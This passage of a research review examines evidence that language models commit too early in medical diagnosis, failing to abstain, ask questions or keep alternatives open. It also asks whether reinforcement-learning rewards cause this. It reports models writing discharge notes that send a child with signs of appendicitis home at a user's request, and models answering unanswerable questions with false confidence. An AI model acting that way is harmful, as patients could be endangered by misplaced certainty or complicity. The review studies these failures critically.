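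Although the models could abstain, on average they chose an option on about 70% of the altered questions in both sets, with rates for individual models between 53% and 82%. When the researchers added a safety instruction that a model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, the average fell to about 48%. The table shows how often each model committed inappropriately in this test and in two tests of open conversation. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary prompt and the second is for the prompt with a safety instruction.

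| Model | MedQA, correct option deleted | HealthBench questions | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64%, 42% | 21%, 16% | 74%, 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81%, 65% | 25%, 19% | 59%, 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75%, 29% | 24%, 16% | 90%, 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55%, 48% | 34%, 28% | 77%, 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78%, 53% | 45%, 38% | 91%, 82% |

Choosing a wrong option in an exam may be a test-taking habit rather than premature closure. Suppose a question describes the chest-pain patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis, but the researchers have deleted A. B is then the most likely of the remaining options, and most students would pick it without believing that the patient has it. A model that has seen thousands of exam questions could reasonably interpret "choose the best answer" as requiring a choice.

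The effect of the safety instruction suggests that habit explains part of the result. If the instruction had only made the models more cautious, they would also have abstained on many intact questions. That happened with Grok 3, but the other four models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on those questions. In many cases, these four could apparently detect that no option fitted, but had answered anyway because the ordinary prompt allowed it.

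Habit is a weaker explanation for the remaining errors. Even when explicitly told to abstain, those four models chose an option on 52% of the altered MedQA questions. Their confidence would help to distinguish habit from premature closure, since a model that picks B with 35% confidence is choosing the least bad option, while one that picks B with 95% confidence has settled on a wrong diagnosis. The models had to state their confidence with every choice, but Handler and colleagues report only how often they chose an option.

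The test also differs from premature closure because the description of the patient is complete. A model needs to think of a diagnosis that nobody has offered, not wait for more evidence. A doctor faces a similar task when a referral letter suggests the wrong disease. Failing at this task is a weakness, but it shows little about whether a model would order the test for C.

### When the question is too vague

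The conversations are closer to ordinary use. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, contains 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Handler and colleagues selected 861 of them in four groups: 181 vague questions with no sign of danger, 180 vague questions that might be urgent, 250 that called for some expression of uncertainty, and 250 that gave enough context for a direct answer. A second language model judged whether each response showed premature closure, using a different rule for each group.

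The average rate across the five models was 30%, but that includes 250 questions for which a direct answer was appropriate. If those contributed no errors, the rate on the other 611 was about 42%. Most of the errors came from the vague questions with no sign of danger. The rate on these ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1 and averaged 81%. On the possibly urgent questions, it ranged from 5% to 36% and averaged 19%.

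Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit signs of danger but not to missing context. That is plausible, but part of the contrast comes from the labelling rules. A response to a low-risk question counted as premature closure if it answered without seeking clarification, while a response to an urgent question counted if it gave advice without sending the patient for care. A model that never asked questions and always added "see a doctor today" would therefore fail almost every low-risk question and pass almost every urgent one.

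The low-risk rule also counts some responses as closure even though they kept the diagnosis open. In the paper's example, a patient describes recurring hand tremors with little other detail. Grok 3 responded with a detailed differential, some interim advice and a recommendation to seek follow-up care. The response met few of the physicians' criteria, scoring 0.08, and Handler and colleagues present it as closure. With the safety instruction, the model mentioned possible causes only briefly, put evaluation by a professional first and explained when to seek emergency care, which raised the score to 0.75. The first response was poor because it didn't ask about the tremor, but it listed several causes without settling on one. The 81% is therefore best read as the rate of failing to ask for more information.

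The prompts may have made asking less likely. The ordinary prompt instructed the model to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". The safety version added instructions to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and to express uncertainty when information was insufficient. Neither included an instruction to ask the patient questions, and a response that expressed uncertainty without asking one could still fail the low-risk rule. This may be partly why the safety instruction lowered the overall rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points. It worked better on urgent questions, where Grok 3's rate fell from about 20% to 6%. When the context was sufficient, models rarely asked for clarification or sent the patient elsewhere (3.5% of responses with either prompt), so the improvement didn't come from a general reluctance to answer.

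Physicians wrote the 191 adversarial queries to provoke unsafe answers, and the models gave unsafe answers 78% of the time on average. One query describes a five-year-old with three days of pain in the lower right abdomen, fever, nausea and several physical signs of appendicitis. It then asks for discharge notes that send the child home with oral antibiotics and an appointment the next morning. With both prompts, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote notes endorsing the plan. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but went along with the plan, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

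In some of these responses, the model correctly named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but still documented the discharge instead of contradicting the user. This failure could kill the child, but considering more diagnoses would not have prevented it. The physicians also designed these queries to cause failures, so the 78% is a poor estimate of how often models fail in normal use.

Handler and colleagues attribute all three results to one broad tendency to answer. The models' rankings don't fit this explanation well. Claude Opus 4.7 chose a wrong option most often in the exam test but did best on the adversarial queries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the exam test but second worst on HealthBench. Five models are too few to be sure, but the rankings suggest that exam habits, failure to ask and compliance with bad instructions are at least partly separate. The scoring may also be biased,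 because the main results use GPT-5.4's labels and GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on HealthBench. As a check, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the same responses, and the two sets of labels agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Lists of diagnoses

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models can produce a differential diagnosis. The researchers gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, released in the second half of 2025. As each case unfolded, the models answered questions about the differential, then tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off.

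Models did worst on the differential diagnosis and best on the final diagnosis. They often failed more than 80% of the differential questions. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, states that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. It also states that every model failed more than 80% of the differential questions, which is stronger than the paper's wording.

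The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring. Each question offered several diagnoses and asked the model to select all that applied, and a model failed if it left out one correct diagnosis or included one wrong one. Suppose a question lists eight diagnoses and a model judges each of them correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all eight right in only 0.8⁸, or 17%, of cases and fails the other 83%. A final diagnosis usually requires only one correct judgement. In a regression that used accuracy instead of complete success, models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses, a far smaller gap than the failure rates suggest.

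Rao and colleagues interpret the result as premature closure, writing that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where clinicians preserve uncertainty. The failure rate can't show this, because selecting too many diagnoses counts as a failure just as selecting too few does. The study also had no clinicians for comparison. The differential came first in each case, when the model had the least information, which may explain some of the difference.

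Evidence from an emergency department contradicts the idea that models are especially weak at that early stage. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, with two experienced physicians on the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital. The model and each physician wrote a differential diagnosis from the same records at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

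| Stage of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead over the two physicians was widest at triage, when a nurse had recorded little more than the main complaint and vital signs. At that stage, o1 found the diagnosis in 51 patients and the better physician found it in 42. By admission, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

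The same study tested o1-preview, an earlier version from September 2024, on 143 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of cases, and the first item was correct in 52%. In about a quarter of the cases, the model listed the correct diagnosis but ranked another first, so a user who asked for a single answer would not have seen it. The list included the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases published before the end of the model's training data and 74% of those published after. The difference was not significant, so memorised answers probably explain little of the result.

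One measure in the study bears directly on diagnosis C. For 18 teaching cases, physicians had listed the diagnoses too dangerous to miss at triage. In the median case, o1-preview named 92% of them, but in a quarter of the cases it named 62% or fewer. The share it named didn't differ significantly from that of doctors or GPT-4.

These experiments asked for lists, so they can't show what the models do when nobody asks for one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the emergency task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Doctors had admitted all the patients, so the sample leaves out anyone sent home with the wrong diagnosis. The comparisons outside the emergency department are also weaker because they set new model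 results against doctors' scores that other graders had given for earlier publications, as allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*.

The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit if the right diagnosis was anywhere on the list and did not penalize extra diagnoses, while the study of 21 models counted a single extra diagnosis as a failure. A model that lists too many possibilities would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A third study, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), compared models with physicians on records of acute poisoning. A DeepSeek model's differentials received near-perfect scores, but physicians were significantly better at the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the correct diagnosis in the differential without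 ranking it first.

The blood-cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this explanation. All 32 models scored lower on differential reasoning than on the other two components, with averages of 44% for differential reasoning, 67% for diagnosis and 59% for treatment. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the models had to find the evidence themselves. But the differential earned 89% of the available points on a separate rubric, which covered only the written reasoning of 17 models. Some alternatives may therefore have appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, as happened in the experiment with the man coughing blood.

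### Changing a judgement when evidence arrives

A model can produce a good list of diagnoses and still fail to revise it when new facts arrive. Medical educators test this skill in doctors with script concordance questions. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment and adds one new fact. The doctor then rates how far that fact changes the judgement, usually on a five-point scale. For the chest-pain patient, the question might propose C and add a negative blood test, and the doctor would decide whether C is now much less likely, slightly less likely or just as likely as before. A panel of experts answers the same question, and a response earns more credit the more of them chose it.

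McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased, for a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports scores for four models from 2024: GPT-4o 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models did as well as medical students or better on several of the collections but didn't reach the level of senior residents or fully qualified specialists. The ranking is unusual because o1-preview, the only one of the four designed to reason at length, normally beat GPT-4o on medical tests.

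Low scores can result from two opposite mistakes. In the ICT&health article *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy says that advanced models often fail to update their conclusions when information about the patient changes, and that they overestimate the relevance of trivial details. The first mistake resembles premature closure, while the second involves changing conclusions too easily. A total score doesn't show which mistake is more common.

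A model can also agree with a panel and still be wrong, since doctors' own probability estimates can be far off. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, compares estimates from o1-preview, GPT-4 and 553 practitioners with reference ranges that experts derived from published research. The figures below are median estimates of the probability of disease.

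| Suspected disease | When | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Before the test | 25–42% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Pneumonia | After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | Before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | After a positive result | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | Before the test | 1–4.4% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
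| Reduced blood flow to the heart | After a positive result | 2–11% | 10.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | Before the test | 0–1% | 15% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary tract infection | After a positive result | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

When estimates after negative results are included, o1-preview had a smaller average error than the practitioners in 11 of 12 comparisons. Its estimates for breast cancer and heart disease were close to the reference range, while practitioners overestimated the risk several times over. Such a model could lose marks on a script concordance test for disagreeing with doctors who were wrong, although expert panelists may well judge better than the average practitioner.

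The urinary infection case is the exception, and there the model's error would encourage early closure. The model moved from 15% to 90%, which implies that a positive result is about 51 times as common in infected patients as in others. The upper ends of the reference ranges imply a factor of about nine, which would have raised 15% to only 61%, so the model both started too high and gave the test too much weight. A doctor who accepted the 90% would probably treat the infection and stop looking for another cause. The model's estimate for pneumonia after a positive result was also at least 30 points too high, as were those of GPT-4 and the practitioners. The table covers only four diseases and two old models, but it shows that a model can be better than doctors on average and still greatly overestimate the probability of disease in particular cases.

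Braitsch and colleagues tracked diagnoses over whole cases. In 630 model-case pairs, the model gave a diagnosis in both the first and last rounds. The first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right in 323 pairs, and 212 of these (66%) were still wrong or partly right at the end. Of the 307 correct first diagnoses, 151 (49%) remained fully correct. The researchers write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but these counts give a ratio of about 1.3.

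They call the pattern anchoring, which means holding on to a first impression, but some of it reflects a stricter standard in the last round, which required the exact genetic subtype, not just the disease. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone-marrow disorder in the first round and correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia in the last. The models lost credit because they didn't give the full classification needed for treatment, and 26 of the 29 that had started with a correct diagnosis counted as deteriorating.

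The models also differed widely in how often they corrected their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, corrected all six of its wrong or incomplete first diagnoses, and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, corrected seven of eight. Qwen3 Next 80B, a smaller model from 2025, corrected one of 14. Newer models scored higher overall, so results from 2024 models probably overstate the problem in later models.

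### Too few tests, or too many?

The blood-cancer study is the most direct test of whether models end an investigation early, because the models had to request each piece of information. They averaged 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the last. Clinically, a test is worth doing if it could change the treatment, so stopping without the genetic results was premature in many of these cases.

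Models that obtained more of the available information were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that more requests would have helped, since a model that knows more haematology is likely both to ask for the right results and to interpret them well. The format may also have limited the number of requests. About 41% of requests returned no information, because the request was invalid, the result wasn't available yet or the system directed the model to a similar item. The software also ended a case after too many wrong requests. The results include no doctors working through the same cases, so they don't show how much information a specialist would have requested.

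Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. On a ten-point scale for documenting clinical reasoning, 91% of the evaluations reached the threshold for high quality. Brodeur and colleagues used the original version of the scale, and o1-preview got a perfect score in 78 of 80 evaluations, compared with 28 of 80 for experienced physicians. The scale rewards well-written explanations, so it can't show that a model failed to order a test. Still, models with higher scores tended to be more accurate in the blood-cancer study (a correlation of 0.56), although the paper's abstract describes scores and accuracy as decorrelated.

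Other studies find the opposite error. In an early example, *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested two GPT models on emergency department decisions about admission, scans and antibiotics. According to UCSF (2024), the researchers' university, the models tended to recommend these services more often than patients needed them, and GPT-4 was 8% less accurate than resident physicians.

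Later models seem to share the tendency. *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) compared models with physicians on three decisions: whether patients could look after themselves, whether they needed a clinic visit, and whether they needed tests or a referral. Most models did about as well as the physicians on the basic version of each case. When the researchers varied the cases, most models were more likely than the physicians to escalate care unnecessarily. Qwen2.5-32B (2024) did so less often than several others on the self-care decision, but made substantially more harmful errors on some of the variations.

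*Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, October 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. *AI Models Recommend Triple the Medical Costs* (Yesil, 2026), a company blog post, reports a similar difference and adds that the recommendations of models told to be conservative still cost 1.4 times as much as doctors' choices. Cost is a rough measure of excess, because one expensive scan can outweigh many blood tests, and the physicians may have ordered too little. Another post on the same blog, *AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses* (2026), reports that models usually resist ordering low-value tests, but a long list of tests can still be expensive even if each one is defensible.

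The findings of over-ordering and early stopping are compatible because the studies used different tasks. Models readily recommend that someone else investigate, but are less reliable when they have to investigate themselves. In a written care plan, a model can recommend ten tests in one sentence without having to do any further work. In the blood-cancer study, it had to request one item at a time, read the result and decide whether to continue. The HealthBench results fit this pattern, since the models usually sent urgent patients for care but seldom asked for more detail when a question was vague.

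A long list of tests can also omit the most important one. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview which tests it would order next in 136 of the published cases, and physicians judged the plan correct in 87.5% of them. The preprint reproduces one of the failures, which involved a patient with encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function. A blood ammonia test led to the diagnosis. The model proposed 20 investigations, including a bone-marrow biopsy, an echocardiogram and screening for heavy metals, but not an ammonia test.

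## Is the reward to blame, or something else in training?

Current models often commit too early on clinical tests, but that doesn't show that the reward taught them to. Before RLVR, a model has learned from text and worked examples, and it has usually gone through preference training, in which people compare responses and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Any of these stages, or the wording of the test, could make a model commit too early.

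### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | How it could lead to early commitment | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Binary correctness reward | Alternatives and "I can't tell yet" earn nothing | The behaviour grows during RLVR and changes when only the reward changes |
| Published cases | Case reports tend to end in one confirmed diagnosis, so the model seldom reads about doubt that stays open | The behaviour is present before any later training |
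| Multiple-choice format | The question offers a short list and no way out | It shrinks when the question includes an option to abstain |
| Preference training | People may favour helpful, confident replies | It grows during preference training |
| Missing medical knowledge | The model can't tell which finding is absent or what else would fit | It shrinks in larger and more accurate models |
| Instructions | The prompt asks for an answer | It changes with the prompt while the model stays the same |

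Several of these causes may operate at once and affect different behaviours. For example, preference training could make a model stop offering alternative diagnoses, and RLVR could make it stop abstaining.

### Early commitment before RLVR

Misleading suggestions led medical language models to wrong answers before RLVR became common. For *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) took 1,273 MedQA questions and added a sentence to each that favoured a wrong answer. They used seven kinds of sentence, each imitating a bias known in doctors. One kind describes a recent patient with similar symptoms who had the condition given in the wrong answer, and another says that most colleagues believe the wrong answer. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on the altered questions, which they called BiasMedQA.

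Every model became less accurate. GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly and lost about 5 percentage points on average, while the largest Llama 2 model lost about 20. The paper's figures for these drops are inconsistent, so the sizes are approximate.

The sentence closest to premature closure told the model that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer. It lowered GPT-4's score by only 0.2 points, compared with 14 for the sentence about colleagues. The models seem to have been influenced more by other people's opinions than by their own supposed conclusions, although telling a model that it was confident is not the same as letting it reach a conclusion.

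In the same study, about 5% of the questions refer to a photograph that the dataset doesn't include, which makes them a small accidental test of whether models answer without evidence. GPT-4 sometimes replied that it needed more information, but GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral guessed every time. The prompt included the instruction to "respond with only a single letter and nothing more", which may explain much of the guessing.

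These models came out in 2022 and 2023. Not all of their developers have published full training details, so we can only infer from those dates that the models were trained without RLVR. If that's right, a model can commit too early without RLVR. RLVR could still make the problem worse, and only comparing models before and after RLVR can show whether it does.

### Recovering from a wrong first guess

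Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, and most of their results are evidence against the reward being the cause. They made each model begin its reasoning with a wrong answer, followed by a remark that the model wasn't sure and should think more. They measured how much accuracy fell across 11 sets of biomedical questions.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong first guess | Relative loss |
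|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, imitation only | 51.9% | 32.6% | 37% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, with reinforcement learning | 52.9% | 45.2% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no medical training | 44.4% | 29.3% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning only | 54.3% | 37.3% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation only | 56.1% | 45.3% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 58.8% | 47.2% | 20% |

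HuatuoGPT-o1 with reinforcement learning lost less than half as much as the version trained only by imitation. But Thapa and colleagues retrained the imitation version themselves, so the two may differ in other ways. In the Llama experiments, where they controlled both training stages, reinforcement learning hardly changed the relative loss.

They also trained the imitation-trained Llama model on another 7,627 difficult questions in two ways. Imitating worked answers raised the relative loss to 27%, while reinforcement learning on the same questions left it at 20%. This is some of the best evidence for separating the effect of the reward from that of the training material, and here imitation did more damage than the reward.

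A binary reward could plausibly help with this task, because a model gets more reward if it abandons a wrong guess and finds the right answer. But each question has one correct option, and the planted text prompts the model to reconsider, so the test measures whether a model can correct a mistake. A model could do that well and still drop diagnosis C in the chest-pain patient.

The worked examples had a larger effect than the reward. When Thapa and colleagues inserted wrong first guesses into a quarter of the examples that Llama imitated, the relative loss fell from 19% to 5%.

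### Does reasoning training reduce abstention?

The evidence on abstention is less favourable to RLVR. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack a necessary fact, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

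The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.46 for its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill. It was 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.43 for its reasoning version, s1.1. Both reasoning versions declined to answer less often when they should have, but they were more accurate on answerable questions.

These large drops are weak evidence about the reward, because neither reasoning version went through RLVR. Both learned by imitating written-out reasoning. R1 Distill copied the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a larger model that did go through RLVR, so it may have picked up a habit that the reward created. But the drop could equally come from imitating thousands of solutions that all end in an answer. The researchers also added "Final Answer" after the reasoning models' reasoning, a cue the ordinary models didn't get.

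Tülu 3 allows a more direct test because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. The stages were imitation, preference training, and RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following tasks.

| Stage | 8B accuracy | 8B recall | 70B accuracy | 70B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| After imitation | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| After preference training | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
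| After RLVR | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

RLVR lowered recall by only 0.01 or 0.02, which Kirichenko and colleagues describe as a degradation. This drop is far too small to explain why these models answer a third to a half of the unanswerable questions. The base models already answered about half of them. That fits the explanation based on published text, but base models also follow instructions poorly, which may be why they don't abstain.

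Preference training raised recall by 0.10 at both sizes, the opposite of what the preference explanation predicts. Some of the gain may come from Tülu's training data, which included examples from one of the benchmark's sources. The averages also obscure a sharp fall in the 8B model's recall on questions that lacked necessary context, the ones most like a clinical case with a missing test result. That fall happened during imitation, before preference training or RLVR had begun.

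Preference training is still a more likely cause of overconfidence and the loss of alternatives. Hu and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report as evidence that base models are often well calibrated, and argue that preference training then degrades their calibration. They also cite research in which each stage, from imitation to preference training, reduced the variety of a model's outputs. In the training experiments on confidence, the models were already overconfident before RLVR, so RLVR can't have been the original cause.

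AbstentionBench includes one medical dataset, MediQ. It removes everything about the patient from MediQ's multiple-choice questions, so no answer has any support. Abstention recall on these questions was nearly zero at its lowest. This is a serious failure, but it does little to identify the cause, because a model that almost never abstains before reasoning training can't get much worse.

### The reward and the questions together

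The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce abstention comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition problems with the binary correctness reward. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less often after training.

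The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" was the correct response and earned a reward of 1. After this training, the same Qwen model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on a set of ordinary school problems fell from 90% to 85%.

A reward for correct answers discourages abstention most strongly when abstaining is never the correct answer. Filters that keep only unambiguous medical questions, like the one used for HuatuoGPT-o1, create this situation. If HuatuoGPT-o1's developers had kept some unanswerable cases and rewarded abstention on them, the same scoring rule might have had a different effect.

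Shi and colleagues' experiment didn't include a model trained to imitate solutions to the same problems, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice on problems that always have answers. Their success with unanswerable questions may also partly reflect excessive caution. The Qwen model refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, and the researchers didn't test the Qwen model on factual questions that have answers.

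Other experiments have changed the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that raising or lowering the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for identifying the missing information, and it improved at abstaining and at explaining what it needed. These results show that rewards can influence abstention, which makes it more plausible that a reward with no credit for abstaining suppresses it.

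### Does the model lack knowledge or permission?

Missing knowledge explains some errors better than others. In BiasMedQA, the most accurate model was also the hardest to mislead, as expected if missing knowledge makes models easier to mislead. The main exception was PMC-Llama, a medical model whose accuracy fell by only about 10 points, but it started at 33% and had little to lose.

Llama 3.1's size made little difference to how often it abstained when it should have. In AbstentionBench, the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions had abstention recalls of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

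One example from AbstentionBench shows this in a model's written reasoning. The question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, but the researchers had removed the ladder's length and the speed of its base. The s1.1 model notes several times that the length is missing. It tries lengths of five and six metres, finds that they don't match the options, and picks one of the options anyway.

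*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain more when the format allows it. The study took questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, used GPT-4.1-mini to remove details needed for the answer, and added an option to abstain. Adding the option increased the models' measured uncertainty much more than removing the details did.

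Part of this result follows from how the researchers measured uncertainty. They counted how many options they had to include to have a 90% chance of covering the correct one, and adding an option can by itself increase that count. Still, the weak response to missing details is worrying. Medical annotators judged abstention appropriate for 78% of a sample of the altered questions, but the models abstained in only 13% of the cases where the annotators thought they should. The models were given the option to abstain, so a lack of permission can't explain those failures.

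Explicit instructions help more. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models. The safety instruction in Handler and colleagues' exam test also helped, but the models still gave many inappropriate answers. Instructions therefore explain a substantial part of the behaviour, but something else must explain the rest.

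### More reasoning is not more reinforcement learning

Some studies compare a model's quick and slow modes, which might look like a test of reasoning training. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking each of 193 questions from a British postgraduate medical exam three times. Instant got 94.8% of its answers right and Thinking 97.2%. Judged by the majority answer to each question, Thinking alone was right on six questions and Instant alone on one. That difference was not statistically significant, although an analysis of the individual answers did favour Thinking.

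Two reviewers assigned each wrong answer to one of 15 types of error, including premature closure. Most of Instant's errors came from misreading the question or preferring familiar diagnoses, while Thinking's were spread more evenly. These patterns are uncertain because the two modes gave only 46 wrong answers in total. The categories also overlap, since "satisficing", or accepting the first plausible option, is hard to distinguish from premature closure. Because the reviewers examined only wrong answers, they couldn't detect cases where a model settled on a diagnosis too early but happened to be right.

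Even a large difference between the two GPT-5.2 modes would show little about the reward, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how they differ internally. They may differ in training, in amount of reasoning, or in both. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, and so the probability of every answer it might give, while extra reasoning at the time of use lets the model write more before it answers without changing its parameters.

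Comparisons within a single model avoid that uncertainty. Machcha and colleagues turned the "thinking" mode of Qwen models on and off, and the models were slightly less likely to abstain with it on. Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, which made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and worse at abstaining on one set of mathematics problems. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had no consistent effect. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to invent the missing fact, but these tests can't show whether a reward taught it to do so.

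### What differences between models and prompts can show

Models trained with RLVR differ widely in how much accuracy they lose after a wrong first guess. When Thapa and colleagues planted one, o4-mini lost almost none, DeepSeek-R1 lost 5% and Qwen3-235B lost 14%. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, lost 7%, within the reasoning models' range. In AbstentionBench, o1 abstained as often as Llama 3.3 70B.

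The reward could still be responsible even if trained models differ widely in how often they commit too early. Suppose reinforcement learning makes every model commit too early in another 10% of cases. A model that started at 45% would end at 55%, and one that started at 70% would end at 80%. Comparing the two after training would show the 25-point difference that was already there, but not the 10 points that training added to both.

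The variation counts against the idea that RLVR pushes every model to the same end point, such as never abstaining. The size of the change also appears to vary. Tülu's recall fell by 0.02 at most, while the Qwen model's refusals in Shi and colleagues' experiment fell by 22 percentage points. This is probably partly because the two tests used different questions and amounts of training.

Similarly, training isn't necessarily harmless just because an instruction can make the model abstain. The reward could still have caused the behaviour the model shows without that instruction. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the rate of early commitment from 40% to 70%, and a safety prompt then lowered it to 48%. The reward would still have added 30 percentage points in ordinary use, because few patients write safety prompts. The prompt's effect shows only that the model can still abstain after training,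 and so that the harm depends on context.

### An experiment that could identify the cause

A decisive experiment would start with one model, train copies of it on the same cases, and change only the reward. Every copy would use the same algorithm, drift penalty, prompt and number of updates. Researchers would test the starting model and each copy in the same way. They would need at least four versions:

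- **Binary reward:** the copy earns the binary correctness reward for its leading diagnosis.
- **Probability reward:** a proper scoring rule scores the probabilities it gives to the whole differential.
- **Shuffled reward:** the copy receives the same mix of ones and zeros, assigned at random, which shows what the algorithm does without useful feedback.
- **Imitation:** the copy learns from written answers to the same cases, which shows the effect of the cases without a reward.

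All the versions should use the same answer format, with a leading diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities, and a decision to order a test or stop. In the DDXPlus experiment, the reward and the format changed together, and writing a list might itself keep the model from dropping alternatives. Training one more version with the binary reward and only one diagnosis per answer would measure the effect of writing a list.

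The cases matter as much as the rewards. Some should resemble the chest-pain patient, where the same findings lead to different confirmed diagnoses in known proportions. If every case's text settles the diagnosis, the binary reward gives the model no reason to drop a plausible alternative. Hu and colleagues suggest pairing answerable cases with underspecified ones, which would show whether a model responds to the missing finding. Researchers should also run the experiment with and without underspecified cases in training, since a few unanswerable problems made such a difference in mathematics.

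| Behaviour | Measurement before and after training | Change that would implicate the binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Giving one answer only | Number of diagnoses when the prompt doesn't specify how many | Falls more than with the other rewards |
| Losing the alternatives | Coverage in a requested list and in 30 separately sampled answers | Falls, especially for dangerous but less likely diagnoses |
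| Overstating confidence | ECE and Brier score on new cases, with an identical request for confidence | Confidence rises more than accuracy |
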